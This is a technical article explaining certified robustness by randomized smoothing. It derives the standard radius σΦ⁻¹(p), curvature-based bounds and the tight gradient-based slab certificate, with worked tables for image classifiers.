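# Gradient and curvature information in randomized smoothing certificates

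## How a smoothed classifier is certified from one probability

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable guarantee against small changes to the input. Such guarantees are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's label. Many defences against them have failed once someone devised a stronger attack. A certified defence instead gives a distance for each input, with a proof that no alteration smaller than that distance can change the label, whatever method the attacker uses.

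Randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original model on each and returns the most common label. A small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only a little, so the probability of each label also changes only a little. The usual guarantee follows from a single number, the probability of the winning label. Researchers have since looked for slack in the standard proof, trying to get a larger guarantee by also using how steeply that probability changes (its gradient) and how sharply it can bend (its curvature).

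### The vote and the radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the formulation that later work has kept. The original model, called the base classifier f, returns a class label for any input x. The smoothed classifier returns the label f gives most often for x + ε, where ε is a noise vector whose coordinates are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

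Let p be the probability that f returns the winning class under this noise, written p(x) as a function of the input. In the proofs below, f(x) = 1 means that f returns that class and f(x) = 0 means that it returns any other class, so p(x) is the average of f(x+ε) over the noise. The proofs assume nothing else about f, which can be a neural network of any size.

The certified radius is a distance around x within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps its answer. The distance is Euclidean (ℓ2), meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. According to Cohen and colleagues, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

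A certified radius does not show that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong class. Experiments therefore report certified accuracy at a radius R, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R.

In the formulas, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal bell curve at z. The inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.842 because 80% of draws fall below 0.842, and Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0.

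If p(x′) exceeds 1/2 at a nearby point x′, no other class can beat the winner there, however many classes there are. So the other classes can be treated as one, and it is enough to find how far the input can move before p(x′) could drop to 1/2.

### The worst case is a half-space

Suppose we have measured p at x and know nothing else about f. If an attacker shifts the input by a vector δ, the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape but moves its center from x to x + δ. The proof by Cohen and colleagues finds the lowest value that p(x+δ) could take over all base classifiers with the measured p at x.

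Every point z of the input space has some density under the original cloud and some under the shifted cloud. The ratio of shifted to original density is

exp( δ·(z−x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends on z only through δ·(z−x), which measures how far z lies in the direction of the shift, and it grows with that distance. The worst possible f gives the winning class a region that holds exactly a share p of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. This region is built by adding points in increasing order of the ratio until it holds p of the original cloud. Any other region with the same share replaces some of these points with points of higher ratio, so it holds more of the shifted cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 for the design of statistical tests.

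The resulting region is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift carries the input straight towards that boundary, and the probability of the winning class becomes

p(x+δ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as the expression inside Φ is positive, so the smoothed classifier cannot change its answer while |δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p). This radius is 0.253σ for p = 0.6, 0.842σ for p = 0.8 and 2.326σ for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25, a noise level that Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet, the radii are 0.063, 0.210 and 0.582. The radius grows without limit as p approaches 1.

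Earlier proofs by Lecuyer and colleagues, using differential privacy, and by Li and colleagues, using information theory, gave smaller radii for the same noise. No later proof can improve on σΦ⁻¹(p) from p alone, because for any longer shift, a half-space classifier with the same p changes its answer. A certificate with this property is called tight. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, still describe the Neyman–Pearson argument as the standard analysis.

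The two-way radius, which only distinguishes the winning class from all others, is tight given that information, but using the runner-up's probability can give a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved a version with radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. If p = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 0.767σ, three times the two-way radius. They used the two-way version in their experiments because they observed that the votes that don't go to the winner tend to go to a single runner-up, in which case the two formulas nearly agree. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) argues for the runner-up version at large σ, where the votes spread over more classes. That version can certify an input even when p is below 1/2, but its confidence intervals need extra care because the class probabilities depend on one another. The main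 papers on gradients use the two-way version, which needs only one probability and one gradient.

### Measuring p by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. The smoothed classifier has no closed form, which is why its certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty, according to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps.

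1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent label as a guess at the winner.
2. Draw N new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many of them f assigns to the guessed label.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, the failure probability, usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds 1/2, put it into σΦ⁻¹(p) and report the radius. Otherwise abstain.

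The second step uses a separate batch because the batch used to select the label would overestimate its probability if the label came first partly by luck.

For the third step, nearly everyone uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. For k successes out of N, this is the value of p at which k or more successes would occur with probability exactly α. Any smaller p would make that outcome less likely. If 80,000 of 100,000 copies succeed, the bound is about 0.796, and the radius falls from 0.842σ to 0.828σ. With 800 successes out of 1,000, it falls to about 0.70σ. The bound is slightly conservative. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows this and constructs an optimal interval, which involves a random element.

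Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. A classifier with success probability p succeeds on all N copies with probability p^N, so when all N succeed, the lower bound solves p^N = α, which gives α^(1/N). For N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that can be certified with these settings, even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The limit grows slowly with N, from 2.46σ for 1,000 copies to 4.35σ for a million. Plots of certified accuracy against radius drop suddenly to zero at this limit.

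Using a single graphics card from 2018, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 noisy copies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A certificate that needs more samples to measure a second quantity takes longer.

The guarantee applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a deployed system estimates the vote from a finite sample. Near the edge of the radius, an attacker may be able to push p to just above 1/2. The ideal classifier still returns the right label there, but the sampled vote will often be too close to call, so the system will abstain.

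### The gradient of p, and a second proof

The same radius can also be derived from how fast p(x) can fall. The maximum rate is the length of the gradient ∇p(x), the vector that points in the direction where p rises fastest.

At first sight the gradient looks out of reach. The base classifier has hard labels, meaning that it returns only a class name, so f jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful derivative. But p is an average over Gaussian noise, and the averaging makes it smooth. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that p has derivatives of every order whatever f is. To find the first derivative, write p(x) as an integral over all points y of f(y) times the density of the noise cloud around x. Moving x moves the cloud and leaves f(y) alone, so the derivative acts only on the density. The derivative of a Gaussian density with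 respect to its centre is the density itself times (y−x)/σ², and y−x is just the noise ε. Therefore

∇p(x) = E[ ε f(x+ε) ] / σ²,

where E stands for the average over the noise. In practice one takes the noise vectors on which f returned the winning class, replaces the others by zero, averages and divides by σ². If the failures lie mostly on one side of x, the surviving vectors average to an arrow that points away from them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used this identity, a case of Stein's lemma, and noted that it holds for hard labels. So the same noisy votes that estimate p also contain the gradient, although a usable estimate takes many more of them, and the number grows with the size of the image.

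Salman and colleagues then derived the maximum length of the gradient. The slope of p in the direction of a unit vector u is E[(u·ε) f(x+ε)]/σ². Since p is fixed, f can equal 1 on only a share p of the noise, and the slope is largest when that share consists of the noise vectors with the largest u·ε. The steepest classifier is therefore again a half-space. Since u·ε/σ is standard normal, the slope of the half-space is the integral of zφ(z) from −Φ⁻¹(p) to ∞, divided by σ, which equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.

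Multiplying the gradient's length by σ gives a number without units, the scaled gradient norm s, and the limit becomes

s ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

Only a half-space reaches it, apart from differences on regions of zero probability.

| p | Radius from p alone | Largest possible s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253σ | 0.386 |
| 0.8 | 0.842σ | 0.280 |
| 0.99 | 2.326σ | 0.027 |

By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is ∇p(x) divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))), so its length is at most 1/σ everywhere. A function whose slope is limited in this way is called Lipschitz. Along any path out of x, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) starts at Φ⁻¹(p) and decreases by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2, at any distance less than the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

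Rescaling p by Φ⁻¹ gives a larger certified radius. Salman and colleagues also proved a cruder limit, that the slope of p(x) is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, for every p. With that limit alone, the radius could never exceed 0.63σ, even at p = 1. The finer limit reflects that p(x) must flatten out as it approaches 1, as the last column of the table shows.

### The same p with a different gradient

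In terms of the second proof, the standard certificate allows for the smoothed probability falling as steeply as possible at x and at every point on the way out. This happens for a half-space, and Cohen and colleagues showed that for linear classifiers in general the radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Other classifiers can be robust far beyond the radius certified from p.

Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme case on a line, with σ = 1, where f returns the losing class between −0.524 and 0.524 and the winning class everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input lands in that interval 40% of the time, so p = 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.253. But this 40% is the highest probability for any x, so moving x either way raises p. The smoothed classifier therefore returns the winning class everywhere, and the true radius is infinite.

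The gradient distinguishes this classifier from the half-space. The failures lie evenly on both sides of x = 0, so their contributions to the gradient cancel and s = 0, whereas a half-space with p = 0.6 has s = 0.386. A measured s below φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) rules out the half-space, the only base classifier that brings the boundary as close as σΦ⁻¹(p), so the radius must be larger. It is still finite, because other classifiers with p = 0.6 and s = 0 change their answer at some distance. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, found the worst of these classifiers, in which the winning class fills a slab between two parallel planes.

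Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier (σ = 0.25) to see how far beyond the certified radius R they had to go to find a label change. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%, so no valid certificate could have doubled the radius for those 53%. The experiment doesn't settle whether the radius could be doubled for the other images, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no label change exists.

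Training can also enlarge the certified radius by raising p, without changing the formula. Salman and colleagues trained base classifiers on adversarial examples of the smoothed model, which increased certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. These gains are a benchmark for those from gradient information, and the two methods can be combined.

### Names for the certificates

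Mohapatra and colleagues and Levine and colleagues arrived at the same gradient-based radius independently in 2020, and they numbered it differently.

| What the radius uses | Mohapatra and colleagues | Levine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| p alone | zeroth-order | first-order |
| p and its gradient | first-order | second-order |

Mohapatra and colleagues count the derivatives measured at x. Levine and colleagues' numbering fits the derivative that the proof bounds. The radius from p alone uses a bound on the slope, and the radius from p and the gradient uses a bound similar to one on curvature. Later papers have not settled on one convention. For example, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) groups these two papers under "higher-order" information, then calls the gradient certificate "second-order". "First-order certificate" can therefore mean either radius, so readers have to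 check which convention applies.

The *standard certificate* is the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), which requires measuring only p. The *gradient certificate* is the largest radius that can be proved from p and its gradient. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the gradient certificate is never smaller than the standard one, and that they are equal only when the base classifier is linear.

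## A certificate from a uniform bound on curvature

The gradient at x gives the rate at which p falls there. Certifying a radius also requires a limit on how quickly the slope can steepen away from x. The simplest limit is a curvature bound, a cap on the second derivatives that holds at every input. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used curvature bounds to certify ordinary neural networks without noise. In an appendix, they proved that Gaussian smoothing bounds the curvature of every classifier.

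### Curvature certificates for ordinary networks

The Hessian H of a function of many variables is the matrix of its second derivatives. The function's second derivative along a line in the direction of a unit vector u is uᵀHu. Singla and Feizi applied this to a network's margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, which reaches zero where the rival overtakes. Their method needs two numbers, m < 0 and M > 0, such that the margin's second derivative lies between m and M in every direction at every input.

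The certificate should be the distance from x to the nearest point with zero margin. A direct search for that point can get stuck, because the margin of a network rises and falls irregularly. So Singla and Feizi pick a number η and minimize

½|x′ − x|² + η · margin(x′)

over all points x′. At a point with zero margin the second term vanishes, so the minimum is never more than half the squared distance to the boundary. Every η therefore gives a valid lower bound on the distance. The first term curves upwards at rate 1 in every direction, and for η between −1/M and −1/m the second term cannot cancel that. The sum is then bowl-shaped, and simple descent finds its minimum. Their algorithm tries up to 30 values of η with up to 20 descent steps each. If the final minimum lies exactly on the boundary, the certificate equals the true distance. This happened for 44% of test images on MNIST, a collection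 of handwritten digits, with a two-layer network, and for 20% with a four-layer one.

Finding m and M is difficult. Singla and Feizi compute them from the network's weights, which requires a smooth activation function (the function each neuron applies to its input). This excludes the common ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. For more than two layers, their bound multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices together, and the result can be far too large. In one four-layer network the bound was 343,582, while the largest curvature they measured at test images was about 87, averaged over pairs of classes. Adding a small penalty on the bound during training reduced these figures to 10.2 and 1.7. Test accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.8%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from zero to 93.4%.

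With this training, Singla and Feizi certified 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 for networks of two, three and four layers. The best competing methods in their comparison reached about 45% at each depth. They also compared their networks at radius 0.5 with smoothed versions of the same architectures, which they certified with the standard smoothing certificate. Their method did better with two layers (95.6% against 93.8% for sigmoid activations) and worse with four (91.4% against 93.6% for tanh activations). They cautioned that the results are not directly comparable, since their certificate holds with certainty and a smoothing certificate holds with high probability. On CIFAR-10, their small networks classified only 45% to 50% of images correctly and certified at most 26.5% at radius 0.5.

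*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) extended the approach to convolutional and residual networks by computing the curvature bound layer by layer. It also replaced the iterative search with a formula that needs only the margin, its gradient at x and the curvature bound. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network with 4 million parameters reached 62.1% accuracy, with certified accuracy of 52.1% at radius 0.14 and 29.2% at radius 0.42. With a bound on slope alone, the same architecture reached certified accuracy of 42.7% and 12.6% at those radii, so using curvature improved certified accuracy, though both radii are small.

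### The curvature of a smoothed classifier

Smoothing removes the need to compute a curvature bound from the weights. Theorem 5 of Singla and Feizi states that for any base classifier with outputs 0 and 1, the Hessian of p satisfies

−I/σ² ≤ ∇²p(x) ≤ I/σ²,

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, the second derivative along any line lies between −1/σ² and 1/σ². The bound depends only on the noise level, so the base classifier can be arbitrarily deep and use any activation function.

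The proof takes the derivation of the gradient formula one step further. The first derivative of the Gaussian density was the density times (y−x)/σ², so differentiating again gives two terms by the product rule: one from differentiating the density again, and one from differentiating the factor (y−x)/σ² itself. Writing ε for y−x,

∇²p(x) = E[ f(x+ε) εεᵀ ]/σ⁴ − E[ f(x+ε) ] I/σ².

This is the second-derivative case of a formula that Mohapatra and colleagues proved for derivatives of every order. The first term can only bend p upwards, and the second can only bend it downwards. Dropping the second term and setting f = 1 everywhere in the first therefore gives the upper limit, which is I/σ² because the average of εεᵀ is σ²I. Dropping the first term and setting f = 1 everywhere in the second gives the lower limit, −I/σ².

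*A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017), an optimization paper, had already proved that if a function takes values between −B and B, the second derivatives of its smoothed version are at most 2B/σ² in size. Subtracting 1/2 from f leaves the derivatives of p unchanged and makes B = 1/2, so the bound is again 1/σ².

The certificate below follows from Singla and Feizi's Theorem 5, though they did not build a certificate from it. They mention the theorem in one sentence, as "a separate result", next to their comparison with smoothing. That comparison uses only the standard certificate for the smoothed networks.

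### From the bound to a radius

Take any direction and walk from x in a straight line. At the start, p falls at a rate of at most |∇p|. The slope can then steepen by at most 1/σ² per unit of distance, so after a distance t the rate of fall is at most |∇p| + t/σ². Adding up these rates from 0 to r gives, for every shift δ of length r,

p(x+δ) ≥ p − |∇p| r − r²/(2σ²).

This is a second-order Taylor expansion with the worst possible remainder. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer while the right-hand side exceeds 1/2. Setting it equal to 1/2 and solving the quadratic equation, with s = σ|∇p| for the scaled gradient norm, gives the radius

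r = σ( √(s² + 2p − 1) − s ).

This certificate is the formula of Entesari and colleagues with p − 1/2 as the margin and 1/σ² as the curvature bound. The formula suits smoothed classifiers better than the iterative search, which needs the gradient at hundreds of other points, each requiring a fresh batch of noisy copies.

The radius is largest when the gradient is zero, where it equals σ√(2p−1). For p = 0.6 this is 0.447σ, compared with 0.253σ from the standard certificate. For p = 0.8 it is 0.775σ, which is less than the standard 0.842σ.

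### A smaller constant

The lower bound in the proof of Theorem 5 is loose because it sets f = 1 in one term and f = 0 in the other, and no classifier can do both at once. Bounding the two terms together gives a better constant.

Let u be a unit vector and z = u·ε/σ, which is a standard normal number. The second derivative of p along u is then

E[ f(x+ε)(z² − 1) ]/σ².

The factor z² − 1 is negative only when z is between −1 and 1. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the average is lowest when f = 1 on that interval and f = 0 elsewhere. An antiderivative of (z² − 1)φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral from −1 to 1 is −2φ(1), or about −0.484. The opposite choice of f gives +0.484, because z² − 1 averages to zero over the whole line. So the second derivative lies between −0.484/σ² and 0.484/σ².

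This is the smallest constant that holds for every classifier and every input. If f returns the winning class inside a slab of half-width σ centred on x and nowhere else, then p is 0.683 and the curvature across the slab is −0.484/σ².

With a general constant K in place of 1, the radius becomes

r = (σ/K)( √(s² + K(2p − 1)) − s ).

The table compares the radii. Its last column uses the largest gradient possible for each p, which belongs to a half-space.

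| p | Standard certificate | K = 1, zero gradient | K = 0.484, zero gradient | K = 0.484, largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253σ | 0.447σ | 0.643σ | 0.227σ |
| 0.8 | 0.842σ | 0.775σ | 1.113σ | 0.676σ |
| 0.99 | 2.326σ | 0.990σ | 1.423σ | 1.369σ |

At p = 0.6 with zero gradient, the curvature certificate with K = 0.484 gives about two and a half times the standard radius. At p = 0.99, the curvature certificate gives a much smaller radius than the standard one, whatever the gradient. With zero gradient, the two radii are equal at p ≈ 0.77 for K = 1 and at p ≈ 0.90 for K = 0.484.

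For gradients in between, we can use a test that Entesari and colleagues proved for ordinary networks. If the margin is still positive when the radius from the slope bound is put into the quadratic, the curvature certificate is larger. With K = 0.484, this happens at p = 0.6 if s is below 0.333, where the largest possible s is 0.386. At p = 0.8, s has to be below 0.153, and the largest possible s is 0.280. Both certificates are valid, so one can always report the larger radius.

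Entesari and colleagues also used curvature to prove that a label change must exist within some distance. The same step works for smoothed classifiers. Moving a distance r against the gradient makes p at most p − sr/σ + 0.484r²/(2σ²), and once this bound drops below 1/2, the winning class has lost its majority. For a half-space with p = 0.6, this happens within 0.325σ. Together, the two bounds place the boundary between 0.227σ and 0.325σ, and its true distance is 0.253σ. The upper bound exists only when the gradient is steep enough, which is impossible for p above about 0.64.

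### Why the radius is poor at high p

Even at p = 1, the curvature certificate is at most 1.44σ, or σ with the original constant, whereas the standard radius is unbounded.

The quadratic fails here because it lets p bend downwards at the maximum rate from the start. When p starts at 0.99 with zero gradient and K = 0.484, the quadratic falls to 0.748 after a distance σ, although the standard certificate guarantees at least 0.908 there. Beyond 0.82σ, the quadratic is also steeper than 0.399/σ, the maximum slope of any smoothed probability, so no smoothed classifier could follow it.

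The maximum downward curvature is much smaller when p is near 1. If we fix p and repeat the argument for the smaller constant, the maximum comes from a slab that contains a fraction p of the noise. This maximum is 2cφ(c)/σ², where c = Φ⁻¹((1+p)/2). It equals 0.471/σ² for p = 0.6 and 0.450/σ² for p = 0.8, both close to the uniform bound, but only 0.074/σ² for p = 0.99.

Using 0.074 as the constant for that input would be wrong, because p falls as the input moves away from x and the largest possible curvature rises again, up to 0.484/σ² at p = 0.683. With K = 0.074 and zero gradient, the formula would give a radius of about 3.6σ, but the slab with p = 0.99 loses its majority at about 2.6σ. A valid certificate has to update the curvature limit as p falls.

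The standard certificate also uses a single constant, but that constant bounds the slope of Φ⁻¹(p), which already accounts for the flattening. The quadratic bounds p directly, without that correction.

Motivated by the success of curvature bounds on shallow networks, Levine and colleagues asked whether the gradient could also enlarge smoothing certificates. They replaced the single constant with a bound that depends on p and the gradient.

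## The tight certificate from probability and gradient norm

Mohapatra et al. and Levine et al. each published the gradient certificate in October 2020. Like the uniform curvature bound, it limits how quickly p can fall as the input moves away from x. But this limit depends on p and the gradient, so the radius keeps growing as p approaches 1, whereas the radius from the uniform bound never exceeds 1.44σ.

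### The problem in one dimension

Suppose we know p and the scaled gradient norm s exactly at an input x. Many base classifiers, including the real one, share these two values. For a given shift δ, we want to find the classifier among them with the lowest p(x+δ). The standard certificate solves the same problem without the gradient constraint.

The input may have thousands of coordinates, but only the one along the shift matters. Let z be the noise in that direction in units of σ, so that z is a standard normal number, and let r be the length of the shift in the same units, so that |δ| = σr. Among all noise vectors with a given z, let g(z) be the share on which f returns the winning class. Three averages over z then contain everything the problem needs:

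- the probability at x, E[g(z)] = p;
- the slope of p in the direction of the shift, E[z g(z)]/σ;
- the probability after the shift, E[g(z) exp(rz − r²/2)].

The second average is the gradient formula, with the noise measured along one direction. The third average weights each z by the ratio of the shifted noise density to the original, which also appears in the half-space proof.

The radius does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so the same p and s give the same radius for a small image of a digit and a large photograph. The dimension matters only when s has to be estimated from samples.

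The slope is most negative, at −s/σ, when the shift points directly opposite the gradient, where E[z g(z)] = −s. The proof first solves the problem for this direction.

### The worst base classifier is a slab

We want the function g, with values between 0 and 1, that minimizes E[g(z) exp(rz − r²/2)] while E[g(z)] = p and E[z g(z)] = −s. Levine and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, which build the constraints into the quantity to minimize. Up to a constant, that quantity becomes

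E[ g(z) ( exp(rz − r²/2) − λ₁ − λ₂z ) ],

where the numbers λ₁ and λ₂ have to be chosen so that the two constraints hold. For fixed λ₁ and λ₂, the best g can be found separately at each z. It equals 1 where the bracket is negative and 0 where the bracket is positive.

The bracket is negative where the exponential curve lies below the straight line λ₁ + λ₂z. Since the curve bends upwards everywhere, this can happen on only one interval, from some w₂ to some w₁. In the full input space, the winning class therefore fills a slab between two planes perpendicular to the shift. One plane lies σw₁ ahead of x in the direction of the attack, and the other lies σ|w₂| behind x. If the rear plane moves to infinity, the slab becomes a half-space.

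Mohapatra and colleagues derive the same slab from the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Chernoff and Scheffé published in 1952, and include a short proof of the lemma. In this case, the argument takes four steps.

1. Draw the straight line that meets the exponential curve at w₂ and w₁. Between these points the curve lies below the line, and outside them it lies above.
2. Take any other g with the same p and the same slope. Inside the slab, g is at most 1, the slab's own value. Outside it, g is at least 0, which is again the slab's value.
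3. The difference between g and the slab, multiplied by the difference between the curve and the line, is therefore never negative, and neither is its average over z.
4. The line contributes nothing to this average, because g and the slab have equal p and equal slope. Only the curve's part remains, and it shows that p after the shift is at least as large for g as for the slab.

In the remaining case, the attack is at an angle to the gradient, so p falls less steeply at x and the slab with the same p is further along the attack direction. The weight exp(rz − r²/2) grows with z, so this slab keeps more probability after the shift. The strongest attack therefore moves directly against the gradient, and the ℓ2 radius depends on the gradient only through its norm.

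### The equations for the radius

The slab's planes and the radius follow from three equations:

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = s,

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2.

The certified radius is σr. The first equation sets the probability that the noise falls in the slab. The second sets the gradient by requiring the average of z over the slab, φ(w₂) − φ(w₁), to equal −s. The third gives the shift at which the winning class loses its majority.

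Levine and colleagues reduce the first two equations to one unknown, a′ = Φ(w₂), the share of the noise that lands behind the slab. The front plane then follows from Φ(w₁) = a′ + p. As a′ rises from 0 to (1−p)/2, the gradient falls steadily from its maximum to zero, so a′ can be found by bisection. The left side of the third equation also falls steadily as r grows, so a second bisection gives the radius. Neither search needs another run of the base classifier.

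The preprint of Mohapatra and colleagues has a sign error in Corollary 3.1, which gives the second equation as φ(w₂) − φ(w₁) = s. Their proof correctly sets the average of z equal to −s, but drops the minus sign in the next line. With the printed sign, the slab is reversed, so its far plane faces the attacker. For p = 0.8 and s = 0.140, the radius would be 1.67σ instead of the correct 1.01σ, and with the largest possible gradient it would be infinite. Equation 3 of Levine and colleagues has the correct sign. Their proof omits a factor r in front of z in the exponent, but this does not affect the result, since the argument needs only an increasing, convex curve.

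The radius increases with p and decreases with s. A certificate from samples therefore needs a lower bound on p and an upper bound on s. If the upper bound on s exceeds φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), that bound adds no information and the standard radius applies.

The certificate is tight because the slab is a possible base classifier. For every possible pair of p and s, a slab classifier has those values and loses its majority at exactly σr, so a larger radius would be wrong for that classifier. As with the standard certificate, the tightness holds for the two-way comparison between the winning class and everything else.

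### Worked numbers for p = 0.8

If p = 0.8, the base classifier fails on 20% of the noisy copies. The gradient determines what share of these failures lies on each side of x in the worst case.

| s | Failures ahead | Failures behind | Plane ahead | Plane behind | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.280 | 20% | 0% | 0.84σ | none | 0.842σ |
| 0.210 | 17.9% | 2.1% | 0.92σ | 2.03σ | 0.92σ |
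| 0.140 | 15.4% | 4.6% | 1.02σ | 1.68σ | 1.01σ |
| 0.070 | 12.7% | 7.3% | 1.14σ | 1.46σ | 1.13σ |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1.28σ | 1.28σ | 1.27σ |

The first row is the half-space, which gives the standard radius. As s falls, more of the failures must lie behind x, where they cannot help the attacker, so the front plane moves away and the radius grows. A gradient norm a quarter below its maximum adds only 0.07σ to the radius, and one at half its maximum adds 0.17σ.

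The radius is slightly smaller than the distance to the front plane. With s = 0, when the perturbed input is on the front plane, half of the noise falls beyond that plane and another 0.5% falls beyond the rear plane, 2.56σ away. The majority is therefore lost just before the input reaches the front plane.

The gradient mainly helps in the first part of the path. For a half-space with p = 0.8, p falls to 50% at a distance of 0.842σ, where the slab with zero gradient still has 65%. Further out, p falls almost as steeply for the slab as for a half-space, because the rear plane is too far away to have much effect.

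### Why the gain is limited

Zero gradient is the best case for this certificate, and even then the gain is moderate. Levine and colleagues explain this with the "sandwich" configuration. A zero gradient only requires the failures around x to balance, so they can form two equal groups on opposite sides. An attacker moving towards one group still meets half of all the failures, many more than would lie in any one direction if they surrounded x evenly.

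As a rule of thumb, when the gradient is zero, the radius is close to the standard radius for a classifier that fails half as often, with (1+p)/2 in place of p. The table compares this rule with the exact values.

| p | Standard certificate | Half the largest s | s = 0 | Rule of thumb for s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.8 | 0.842σ | 1.01σ | 1.27σ | 1.28σ |
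| 0.9 | 1.282σ | 1.43σ | 1.64σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.326σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ | 2.58σ |

The rule always overestimates the radius because it ignores the failures behind x. The error is negligible for high p but large at p = 0.6, where the rear plane is only 0.84σ from x and some of the noise still falls beyond it after the shift.

The rule also explains why the gain shrinks as p approaches 1. The normal distribution thins out quickly in its tail, so the plane has to move only a little to halve the failures beyond it. For a plane at a large distance zσ, the move is roughly 0.7σ/z. At p = 0.99 the gain is 0.25σ, or 11% of the standard radius. At p = 0.9999 it is 0.17σ, less than 5%.

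As p approaches 1/2, both radii shrink to zero, but the standard one shrinks faster. At p = 0.55 with zero gradient, the radius is 0.48σ, almost four times the standard 0.126σ. The potential relative gain is therefore largest for inputs with the smallest certified radii.

In absolute terms, the gain is largest at p ≈ 0.69, where a zero gradient adds 0.46σ to the certified radius. No base classifier can gain more than this from its gradient, because the gradient norm cannot be less than zero. With σ = 0.25, the maximum gain is 0.11, equivalent to changing a single pixel by 29 of its 255 brightness steps.

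The tight certificate is also never smaller than the one from the uniform curvature bound, since both use the same two measurements. At zero gradient, the two are close for low p (0.68σ and 0.64σ at p = 0.6) but far apart for high p (2.58σ and 1.42σ at p = 0.99).

### A negative result, and a test on two-dimensional data

Levine and colleagues concluded that the small gain is "a fundamental negative result". Because the certificate is tight, a better proof could not improve it using the same information. They suggested that the result could help in "guiding (or limiting) future research" into higher-order smoothing certificates.

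They also concluded that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) cannot approximate some functions with slope at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. For example, a function can have a rounded peak at x with value Φ⁻¹(0.8) and then fall at almost the maximum rate. If the rounded part is narrow enough, the function reaches zero just beyond 0.842σ from x, even though its gradient at x is zero. For a smoothed classifier with p(x) = 0.8 and zero gradient at x, Φ⁻¹(p) cannot reach zero before 1.27σ.

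Levine and colleagues applied the certificate to the Swiss Roll, a synthetic two-dimensional dataset in which two classes spiral around each other. They drew 100 million noisy copies of each point, a thousand times the usual number, which leaves very little sampling error in two dimensions.

For most points, the gradient barely enlarged the radius. Levine and colleagues attribute this mainly to the standard certificates already being nearly as large as possible. In many places along the boundary, the certified circles of the two classes almost touched, and a valid certificate can't cross the boundary. The radii grew noticeably only near the middle of the class that the other surrounds on several sides, where p is near a local maximum and the gradient is small.

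This pattern fits the theory, because a strip of one class with the other class on both sides resembles the slab, and the half-space gives too small a radius at the strip's centre. Real image classifiers could differ in how often an input sits at such a peak in the smoothed probability. The theorem gives the radius for each pair of p and s, but not how common each pair is.

Mohapatra and colleagues described their ℓ2 gains on real images as marginal. Like Levine and colleagues, they attributed the small gains to existing radii that were already near-optimal.

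### What the negative result leaves open

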